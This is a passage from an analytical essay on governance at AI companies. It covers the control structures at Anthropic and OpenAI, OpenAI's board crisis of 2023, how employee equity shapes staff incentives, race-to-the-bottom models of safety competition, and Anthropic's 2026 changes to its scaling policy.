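If the 85% threshold did survive and the same votes count as on general matters, outside holders could not change the trust without the founders' votes. They have at most 49.9% of the votes, which is at least 35.1 percentage points too few. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9 points, or about 70% of the Class A votes. They own some Class A shares themselves, so they would need somewhat less from outsiders. Holders of just over 30% of the Class A votes could save the trust by refusing to support a change.

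If thezvi's reading is right, the trust has less protection from insiders than this, because the people it is supposed to watch could overrule it with help from their own staff. But Class E votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, so the staff who have pledged the most have the most votes. They may be harder to persuade than ordinary shareholders, though many of them will also trust the founders.

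Stein-Perlman's original worry about Amazon and Google largely stopped applying after the listing, because their Class N shares generally carry no votes. It could apply again when the founders leave. Class F would disappear, Class A shares would carry all the general votes, and under an 85% rule investors could end the trust by themselves. Class N shares also generally gain votes when an unrelated buyer acquires them. A bidder who wanted to run Anthropic purely for profit would then have to win over enough holders to reach 85%, which is difficult but possible.

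### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has stronger formal powers than Anthropic's trust. It appoints every director of OpenAI's for-profit company, not just a majority, and investors cannot vote to abolish it. Its Safety and Security Committee can veto decisions about safety, and so stop the release of a model, without first replacing any directors. That would matter a great deal if a release were days away.

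But nearly every director of the Foundation also sits on the company's board. If the Foundation had eight directors and seven were also directors of the company, removing the company's board would take five votes, at least four of them from people voting to remove themselves. Those people would also have approved most of the decisions in question. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chaired the safety committee, sat only on the Foundation's board when the restructuring closed in 2025, so he did not have this conflict.

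The overlap between the boards does keep the Foundation's directors informed. Most of them are in the room when managers report to the company's board, whereas Anthropic's trustees have to ask what is going on. Separate boards would be more independent but would know less. A company could compromise by keeping the members of its safety committee off the main board while letting them attend its meetings.

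The Foundation also has money at stake. It originally owned 26% of the company, and at that stake a delay that cost OpenAI $2 billion would cost the Foundation $520 million that it could otherwise spend on good causes. Its directors might reasonably hesitate to give up half a billion dollars of medical research for a small reduction in risk, even though they would not lose the money personally. Anthropic's trust does not face this choice because it owns nothing of value.

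Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that the 2025 restructuring solved the underlying problem. He told Gioino that the Foundation's directors are no more constrained than those who dismissed Altman in 2023. Fried expects nothing dramatic from the current board soon because, he says, Altman chose it. But he thinks a structure should be judged over decades and with less friendly successors in mind. He also suspects OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the 2025 agreement if its structure got in the way of a stock-market listing.

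Critics of the Foundation usually worry that it will do too little, but Fried worries that it could do too much. Both could be right at different times, since a board chosen by the chief executive may be passive for ten years and its successors may then use the same powers in ways investors never expected.

### Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, trace this danger to the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. The consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000 and agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. The board's independent directors chose their own successors and could override Unilever on matters of mission. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, describes the merger agreement as unique from the outset.

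The two sides kept their disagreements private for two decades. In 2021 the independent directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that made and sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed. Several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's shares fell by 8% in the first week and by more than a fifth over six months, a loss of at least $20 billion in market value.

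In 2022 Unilever overrode Ben & Jerry's independent directors and gave the brand's Israeli licensee the permanent right to sell its ice cream in Israel and the territories Israel controls. In March 2024 Unilever announced that it would spin off its whole ice-cream business, so that the directors could no longer impose costs on Unilever. Jerry Greenfield, a co-founder of Ben & Jerry's, later quit after Unilever removed the brand's chief executive in a dispute over political activism.

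Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors harmed investors and brought about the result they had tried to prevent. The second claim is mostly convincing, since a licence that might have lapsed became permanent, but it is somewhat overstated. If the directors had done nothing, Unilever would presumably have renewed the licence and the ice cream would have stayed on sale, so their action only made that result harder to reverse.

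The share price is weaker evidence, because other bad news could also explain its fall. In the week of the announcement, Unilever also warned that rising costs would squeeze its profit margins, and in January 2022 its shares dropped when investors learned that it had tried to buy GSK's consumer-health business. One brand's licence in one small country is unlikely to have accounted for most of a $20 billion loss.

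### Guardians whom investors can remove

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. He returned, the directors who had worried about safety lost their seats, and leading safety researchers later left. Fried told Gioino, "I'm not saying these people were bad people," but he thinks their attempt to make OpenAI safer had the opposite effect.

Guardians do not share investors' losses, and investors cannot remove them. Sooner or later, even some sensible guardians will therefore demand a sacrifice that others will not accept. Owners then look for a way around the guardians, or staff leave. The guardians lose their influence over that decision and often over later ones, so the mission is less protected than if they had asked for less.

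This is why Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's design, in which a large majority of shareholders can end the trust, a power Fried calls a "kill switch". Trustees who know about it will push the company some way towards its mission but back down when investors object strongly. Even then, Fried warns, guardians can slow a company in a fast-moving business, because managers have to win the agreement of another group. *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, a summary of the paper, adds that regulators should not count on most companies installing guardians voluntarily, at least without a kill switch.

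A kill switch is most likely to restrain guardians when the public most needs them. Investors might complain about a two-week delay for extra tests but not organise a vote. If the trustees insisted on a year's delay because a model was dangerous, investors could lose tens of billions of dollars and would have a strong reason to organise one. Anthropic said in 2023 that it had created the trust mainly because of "the potential for extreme events". Guardians under Fried's design would be likely to back down in those cases.

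Fried could answer that guardians without a kill switch also lose in extreme cases. OpenAI's investors had no right to remove anyone from its board in 2023, yet most of the directors who had dismissed Altman left within days. If staff and owners can always find a way around a guardian body, making it formally permanent adds little, and a compromise that everyone accepts may achieve more. The disagreement is largely about how easily people can leave or work around the rules. A high threshold falls between the two positions. Under an 85% rule, the trustees could upset most investors and stay in place with the support of slightly more than 15% of the votes.

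Fried gave his assessment in June 2026, before Anthropic had published its plan to give the founders 50.1% of the votes. If those votes count when shareholders decide the trust's future, outside investors no longer control that decision. Trustees would then have more reason to please the founders than to please the investors. That might make a costly delay easier if the founders wanted one, but the trust would struggle to impose a delay they opposed.

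### What three cases can show

Fried and Reiter's sample consists of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Guardians openly defied investors at the first two and lost both times, while Anthropic's have not yet faced such a confrontation. If guardians lost only 22% of confrontations, they would lose two in a row about 5% of the time, and if they lost half, they would do so a quarter of the time. The two cases are also not a random sample, because guardians who quietly persuade managers to be careful produce no lawsuits or headlines for researchers to find.

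The sample also cannot show that a kill switch helps, because neither Ben & Jerry's nor the old OpenAI had one, and no guardian body with one has faced a serious conflict. The preference for removable guardians therefore rests on Fried and Reiter's reasoning about incentives, which is plausible but untested.

OpenAI's nonprofit oversight failed in 2023, but it looks less like a complete failure after the company's 2025 restructuring. Without it, the attorneys general of Delaware and California would have had little to bargain over when they reviewed the restructuring.

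The number of cases also depends on the definition. A broader one would include industrial foundations such as Novo Nordisk's, which has long been able to outvote outside investors without a collapse of this kind. But that foundation has a large financial stake in the company and loses money along with other shareholders when profits fall. The OpenAI Foundation also has a large stake in its company, which may make it less likely to intervene recklessly, but also less likely to intervene when doing so is justified but financially costly.

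Gioino also notes, citing the paper, that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati set up a guardian body when they left OpenAI and founded their own companies. They had seen the 2023 crisis from the inside, so they may have concluded that guardians do not work. They may also have preferred to keep control themselves, or found that investors would not accept the idea after the crisis.

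## Staff, executives and suppliers with a stake in growth

Guardian bodies protect a company's mission mainly from its shareholders. But the people who brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in 2023 were mostly its employees and Microsoft executives, and hardly any of them had a vote on the nonprofit's board. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) generalizes from this case, using "superstakeholder" for a stakeholder, such as an employee or cloud supplier, with a large stake in a company's future profits.

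OpenAI and Anthropic limited their shareholders' power because they expected shareholders to push for profit. But they also paid staff and suppliers partly in shares, which gave these groups the same interest in profit. Staff and suppliers have far more power than most shareholders. A company can carry on as before when an investor sells shares over a board decision, but it may have to stop work if its researchers leave or its supplier withholds computing power.

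### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that AI companies have to pay in shares because they lack cash. This was largely true of OpenAI in its early years. But by 2025 Anthropic had raised billions of dollars and could have paid its leaders in cash. The Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei's pay of nearly $18 million that year still consisted largely of stock and options. Companies also pay in shares to give people a reason to stay, so superstakeholders will not disappear once a company is rich.

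Shares give staff a reason to want a higher valuation, but they don't necessarily make staff favour risk, as they are also supposed to do. Suppose a strategy has a 60% chance of doubling a company's value and a 40% chance of ruining it. An employee with $5 million in shares gains $1 million on average, while one with only a salary has a 40% chance of losing her job and gains nothing if the strategy works. But if the $5 million is nearly everything the first employee owns, she may not want to gamble with it, unlike a venture capitalist who has invested in 30 companies.

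Most companies could survive losing any one AI researcher, even though skilled researchers are scarce. Staff have real power over a board only if many of them threaten to leave together, which is hard to organise because whoever resigns first may find that nobody follows.

OpenAI in 2023 best fits the premise that a supplier could stop a developer's work. Sam Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Anthropic now buys computing power from several companies, so no single supplier could stop it as easily. But PitchBook (2026) describes Amazon and Google as both Anthropic's largest investors and its largest commercial partners. Anthropic can issue them non-voting shares, but that doesn't reduce its dependence on them as commercial partners.

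A supplier that carried out such a threat would also lose a customer and damage its own investment. Microsoft's shares fell by nearly 3% after OpenAI announced Altman's dismissal. Microsoft was in an unusually strong position because it could also offer to hire OpenAI's staff.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members at the time: Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. The bylaws let a majority remove a director in writing, without a meeting or warning.

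On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal*. They gave no examples. Microsoft's executives reportedly heard about a minute before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he quit the company that day.

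By Saturday, staff had reason to worry about money. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the deal was now in doubt. Three former employees who had planned to sell told The Information that they expected either no sale or a lower price.

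On Sunday, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate his return, but the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any other employees who wanted to join them.

Employees began circulating their letter on Monday, threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reports about 500 signatures at first. By the end of the day, 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever signed too, although he had voted for the dismissal three days earlier. Meanwhile, investors explored legal action, customers contacted rival companies, and the head of Salesforce offered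 to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who joined him.

The directors had looked for a solution that did not involve Altman. Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* describes Sutskever's later testimony that they met Anthropic to discuss a merger that would have had Anthropic take over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen.

Late on Tuesday, the two sides agreed that Altman would return. OpenAI announced a new initial board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Heeter and Clark soon reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale would go ahead, with investors buying up to $1 billion of stock. The deal closed in early 2024.

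The directors could not make 747 people work for Altman's successor, even though they had the legal power to remove him and no court or shareholder vote overturned the dismissal.

### Money, loyalty or a silent board

The share sale gave staff a financial reason to want Altman back. If 770 employees had split $1 billion equally, each would have received about $1.3 million, although the actual split was certainly unequal and other holders could sell too. Some investors were reportedly considering writing their OpenAI stakes down to zero.

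The staff who signed probably had motives besides money. The 97% almost certainly included recent recruits with few shares to sell, and carrying out the threat to quit would have destroyed much of the value of everyone's stake. The Irish Times reported that the directors were ready to test whether people would really quit, but the settlement came first, so nobody knows how many would have left.

Many of the signatories must have signed out of loyalty to Altman. He and Brockman may also have campaigned for support. McCauley testified that the directors had heard they were phoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. Toner has since said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not back Altman.

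But some of the most important signatories did not trust Altman. Sutskever testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had compiled evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". He had put this evidence into a 52-page document for the board. He said he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026) quotes him calling the move a "Hail Mary". His OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion by the time he testified. Signing was a way to save both the company and his fortune, so we cannot tell from his choice which mattered more to him.

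Murati also worked to bring Altman back. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that Altman told different people opposite things and was sometimes deceptive with her.

Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed the letter demanding that the directors resign for a reason unrelated to profit. According to a report on SarkariForms, she testified that she expected staff to end up at Microsoft if Altman stayed away, and thought Microsoft would care even less about safety. An employee could therefore sign the letter while sharing the directors' goal.

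The directors made all of this easier by explaining so little. Staff complained in their letter that the board had "never provided any written evidence", as quoted in askhoma's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*. Even Shear, the board's own choice, threatened to resign unless he saw proof of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never received a clear explanation, and called the episode "amateur city".

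The staff also accused the directors of telling OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. That could well be true for a charity whose purpose is to benefit humanity, but it would have frightened anyone whose job and savings depended on the company.

The directors did not publish all their concerns about Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. If staff had read a few such examples on the Friday, some might have sided with the directors, or at least waited. Altman disputes that he was dishonest. He spoke in court of "misunderstandings", and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes him as testifying, "I was not trying to deceive the board." A law firm's review for the new board concluded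 in March 2024 that his behaviour did not require his removal.

Most of this testimony comes from people with something to gain. Sutskever and Murati now run rival companies, and Musk, whose lawyers relied on much of the evidence, owns another. Still, the witnesses were under oath, and their accounts of how they changed sides are unflattering.

The money at stake made OpenAI's possible collapse more alarming, but the staff's threat to leave was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them. Staff paid only a salary could have accepted the same offer and put the directors in the same position. The case is therefore strong evidence that employees and a supplier can defeat a board, but much weaker evidence that they did so to protect their shares.

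### What a falling valuation costs an employee

Employees' shares usually vest over several years, meaning that employees come to own them in instalments for as long as they stay. If the company isn't listed, employees may still be unable to sell their vested shares until the company arranges a sale like the one led by Thrive.

Suppose an employee holds $5 million in shares, of which $3 million have vested, and the company's valuation falls by a fifth.

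| | Vested | Not yet vested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| After the fall | $2.4 million | $1.6 million | $4 million |
| If she resigns before the fall | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million |
| If she resigns after the fall | $2.4 million | Nothing | $2.4 million |

The fall costs her $1 million, or two and a half years' pay on a salary of $400,000. She would lose more if she held options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Using an option to buy at $60 gains her $40 when the shares trade at $100, but $20 when they trade at $80. A one-fifth fall would therefore halve the value of $5 million in such options.

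The delay inequality suggests that even sums this large need not decide her view of every costly delay. If the company is worth $500 billion, she owns 0.001% of it. Suppose a delay would reduce the company's value by $100 billion, costing her $1 million, and would benefit outsiders by $10 billion after rivals had reacted. If the decision were hers alone, she would choose the delay as long as she valued a dollar of benefit to outsiders at more than a hundredth of a cent of her own money.

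She is, however, one employee among thousands. Suppose she values a dollar of benefit to outsiders at ten cents and has a one in 10,000 chance of bringing about the delay by objecting. Objecting is then worth $100,000 to her:

0.1 × $10 billion ÷ 10,000 = $100,000

If objecting also carries a one-in-ten chance of dismissal, she faces an expected loss of $200,000 from her $2 million of unvested shares. She stays quiet, even though she would have chosen the delay if the decision had been hers. In this example, the risk of losing those shares matters far more to her than the fall in the company's value.

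*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers tying employees' shares to safety. A company could grant performance shares, whose number depends on results over about three years, and award more of them if it met safety goals and avoided accidents. But a board that had drifted towards profit could choose safety measures that were easy to meet, so the chapter favours having an outside body, such as Anthropic's trust, judge the results. A harder problem is that some harms may appear decades after employees receive their shares, and few people would take a job that paid them only then.

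Companies could also borrow money and pay staff only in cash, which would give staff less reason to want rapid growth. The chapter describes bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and cheap loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. With either, other shareholders would lose money if the company dropped its aims. Few investors want to buy such bonds, though, especially on the scale AI developers need.

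### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company and not to mention the agreement itself. Under OpenAI's exit documents, those who refused could lose their vested equity, which employees can normally keep when they resign.

The employee in the example gives up $2 million in unvested shares by leaving. If she also kept her freedom to speak, she would lose the full $5 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI over safety concerns in 2024, refused to sign, although he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

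Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it. Critics doubted his claim of ignorance, because documents with his signature gave the company similar powers. OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from their promises not to criticise the company.

Someone who signed because she feared losing $3 million stayed silent whether or not OpenAI would have carried out its threat to take the money. Outsiders therefore cannot infer much from the silence of staff who left OpenAI before May 2024, since people who left with serious worries had the same reason to say nothing as people who left for a better job.

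### Staff and founders who accept a cost

Staff can also use their power to push for caution. If 97% of a developer's employees threatened to leave over a dangerous release, the board would find them as hard to ignore as OpenAI's directors found their staff in 2023.

Some people do give up money for a mission. Sutskever confirmed in court that he turned down a $6 million salary at Google to join OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit with no shares to offer. His later wealth doesn't weaken this evidence much, because he could hardly have counted on it at the time. The motives of someone who joins a leading developer today are harder to judge, because the job may offer both a mission and a fortune.

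Resignations have also hurt OpenAI. Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and built one of its strongest competitors. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on keeping advanced AI under human control, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged the criticism and said that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". TIME reports that Leike joined Anthropic later that month.

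Staff who resign individually seem to have little power over what happens next. OpenAI disbanded Leike's team, and later the group in which Campbell worked on preparing for AGI. Campbell said that about half of her colleagues there left the company rather than take other jobs inside it. She left too, because she saw no role in which she could continue the work, and she testified that OpenAI would find it difficult to achieve its mission without such work. People who leave one at a time hurt the company, but they also give up their chance to argue inside it, and managers who found them inconvenient may be glad to see them go.

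Founders can reduce their own interest in growth by giving their wealth away. Anthropic's founders pledged in its prospectus to give 80% of their equity in the company to charitable causes. A founder with a $20 billion stake would keep $4 billion. If a delay cut the share price by a fifth, the whole stake would lose $4 billion in value, but the part the founder meant to keep would lose only $800 million.

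The other $3.2 billion would come out of the gifts, and a founder who cares about malaria or animal welfare might mind that loss more than his own. The pledge therefore weakens the selfish reason to release a model early but leaves a charitable one. A founder also gives up little until he hands over the shares. The founders have another reason to keep their stock, because those who sell too much can lose their place in Founder LLC, which casts the founders' 50.1% of the votes.

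In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter on pacing AI development. The letter shows that concern about speed extends well beyond a few researchers who have already quit. An employee with $5 million in shares who publicly supports slower development may lose $1 million if it happens.

More people signed than the 747 at OpenAI in 2023, but they came from several companies, all much larger by then. OpenAI alone employed about 4,500 people in 2026, so even if all the signatories had worked there, they would have been less than a quarter of its staff. The signatories would also find it harder to threaten to leave together. In 2023 one company had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, but employees who want the whole industry to slow down gain little by moving to another developer that is racing.

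### How hiring and departures change a workforce

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the people in an organisation become more alike over time, because people apply to places that suit them, managers hire people who fit, and those who don't fit leave. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. Campbell testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on products while she worked there, which gave people who disliked the change a reason to leave.

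Departures and hiring can quickly shift the balance of priorities among staff. In a hypothetical company of 100 employees, 40 put safety first and 60 put growth first. If a quarter of the first group and 5% of the second leave in one year, 30 and 57 remain, and the share who put safety first falls from 40% to about 34%. If the company then hires 213 people to reach 300, and a fifth of the recruits put safety first, the share falls to about 24%.

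In the example, hiring changes the balance more than the resignations do, and the same is probably true of any company that grows this fast. OpenAI had 770 employees during the crisis. Even if all of them had stayed, about 83% of its staff in 2026 would have arrived afterwards. These newer employees joined a company that was already famous and selling products to millions of people, which may have attracted different applicants than the small nonprofit Sutskever joined did.

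Outsiders cannot measure the shift directly because developers do not publish regular surveys of what their employees value. Departures are easier to see than hiring, but they give only a partial view. When Leike, a prominent advocate of caution, left OpenAI for Anthropic, the industry as a whole had as many such advocates as before. People's priorities can also change while they stay at the same company. Someone who joined Anthropic in 2022 mainly for its mission may now hold shares worth many times her salary, and neither she nor her employer can be sure how she would vote on a long delay.

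## Competition between developers

A developer whose owners, directors and staff all want to be careful may still rush because of its rivals. In the delay inequality, k is the fraction of a delay's benefit that remains once rivals react, and their reactions can lower it below zero. Suppose a six-month delay would let a less careful company take the lead, leaving outsiders $2 billion worse off overall. A leader who valued outsiders' dollars as highly as his own would count the full $2 billion as a reason to release now, while one who cared nothing for outsiders would ignore it.

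OpenAI has written that even companies that would prefer to release only safe systems often believe they can't, because others might release theirs first. A company that only wants the revenue can give the same reason for releasing a system that isn't safe.

### The race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

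c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.

Suppose one team has capability 0.6 and chooses safety 0.3, so its score, capability minus safety, is 0.3. A less able team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1 scores 0.4 and wins. The chance of disaster is then 90%, compared with 70% if the more able team had won with safety 0.3.

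The more able team could win by cutting its safety to 0.19, which would raise its score to 0.41. This would lower the chance of disaster from 90% to 81%, because the rival would otherwise have won with even fewer precautions. But the rival can respond by cutting its own safety, and the two may keep undercutting each other until the rival has no precautions left to drop. The more able team then wins with a safety level of about 0.1, and the chance of disaster returns to 90%, although the more able team would now cause it instead of the rival.

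Where the race settles depends on how much the teams mind losing to each other, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, or e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The race above ends at 90% if e = 1, which means that each team considers the other's success as bad as a disaster. When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level settles at

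s = (lead in capability) ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by cutting its own to overtake. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With a lead of 0.5, it can afford total safety.

An impartial developer wants AI to go well whoever builds it, but it can still have high enmity for impartial reasons if it expects its rival to use AI to oppress people. Good intentions therefore make the race safer only if developers also think reasonably well of each other.

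### More rivals, more enmity, more information

For their general results, Armstrong and colleagues give each of n teams a random capability between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. In the simplest case, no team knows any capability, even its own, and all choose the same s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth es more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one race in n that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

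(ε/μ) × es = ε/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they take full precautions. Setting μ = 1 in the formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

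The risk here rises with the number of teams and the enmity between them. It is also higher when teams have information about capabilities than when they have none. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind gives up precautions to stay ahead, while a team with no information can't tell whether giving them up would win it the race.

Extra teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. This happens because only weak teams take risks here, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

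These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, while real developers release new models every few months and can learn from accidents. The modelled teams have no customers, regulators or courts, and a losing team's AI never harms anyone. All teams feel the same enmity towards each other, so the model cannot represent one impartial developer among several selfish ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest refinements, including unequal enmity and uncertainty about capabilities, but leave them for later work. The model is most useful for showing which changes make a race more dangerous.

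### When being careful pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, accept that developers could race to the bottom in this way, but argue that they can also avoid it. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. By cooperation they mean that each developer keeps up an acceptable level of safety work while still competing over everything else. A developer gains from being careful if

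pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

where p is the probability, in its view, that its rival will be careful too. Its payoff is a if both are careful, b if it is careful alone, c if it rushes while its rival is careful, and d if both rush.

In an invented example, two developers each get a payoff of 8 if both are careful and 3 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 10 and the careful one gets 0. Rushing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so trusting the rival to be careful doesn't help. Suppose customers can recognise a careful company and prefer it, which lowers the payoff from rushing past a careful rival from 10 to 6. Being careful then has the higher expected payoff if the probability that the rival is careful is above 0.6. If a regulator also takes 3 from any developer that rushes, being careful is better whenever that probability is above zero.

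Cooperation is therefore easier when developers trust each other more, gain more from being careful together, lose less by being careful alone, gain less by exploiting a careful rival, or suffer more when everyone rushes. Askell and colleagues note that drug companies also gain from being first, yet they do not all cut safety to compete. The researchers think this is most likely because regulation, lawsuits and customers make unsafe products expensive.

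Companies have sometimes set up schemes to regulate themselves. American nuclear operators inspect each other's plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. People generally consider it more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry, possibly because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can punish offenders. AI developers who want to cooperate have to consider competition law. Felstead reports that Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 which kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

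Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is simplified. Companies can be more or less careful, may neglect safety without meaning to, and cannot always tell whether a rival has kept its word. Askell and colleagues also assume at least a moderate advantage in being first, which may not exist, since a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

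They want developers to be more open with each other, because learning that a rival is keeping up its precautions encourages a developer to do the same. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding, which concerns different information, that learning a rival is close to winning encourages a developer to cut corners. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a kind of openness that fits both findings. Each laboratory would name the people who can stop a model and publish how long it spends on building and on checking, without revealing what its models can do.

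### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy in those terms. In February 2026 the company replaced this pledge with narrower conditions.

| | Before 24 February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
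| General rule | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Existing safeguards stay; most stronger ones become recommendations for the whole industry |
| When Anthropic must delay | Whenever its safeguards are inadequate | When it has a clear lead and cannot show that it has contained catastrophic risk, or when all relevant rivals can show this and Anthropic has not matched them |
| If rivals are careless | It may lower its safeguards under an exception | It has no duty to delay unless it is clearly ahead |

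The new duties to delay in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards that it could adopt at a similar cost, but not necessarily to delay a model while it does so.

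Suppose Anthropic has such a model, one careless rival is two months behind, and the other rivals are careful. Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its rivals have strong safeguards. The race model predicts the most danger in close races with mixed standards like this one. If Anthropic did have a clear lead, its duty would last only until it believed the lead was no longer significant, so a long enough delay would end the duty even if the model were still unsafe.

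Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Because this is a statement of willingness, outsiders would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it.

Anthropic mainly justifies the change by arguing that if it paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

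Anthropic (2026) also attributes the rewrite to its danger thresholds, which had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high either. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but uncertain results made a weak case for action. Some of the strongest safeguards may also be beyond any one company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

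The old pledge was weaker than it looked because it had an exception for careless rivals, which appears in a footnote in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

Anthropic first limited this exception to an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The rewrite therefore replaced strong safeguards that Anthropic might lower if rivals were careless with weaker ones that it might raise if rivals were careful.

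Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, at first criticised the change. They think it makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that a leading developer took the danger seriously, while a report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and defends a release anyway will attract less attention. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them too. Some people also lost trust in Anthropic because it had let them believe the pledge was binding.

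They became more positive on closer study, partly because Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about that to a promise it would not keep. The old pledge also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a very expensive response.

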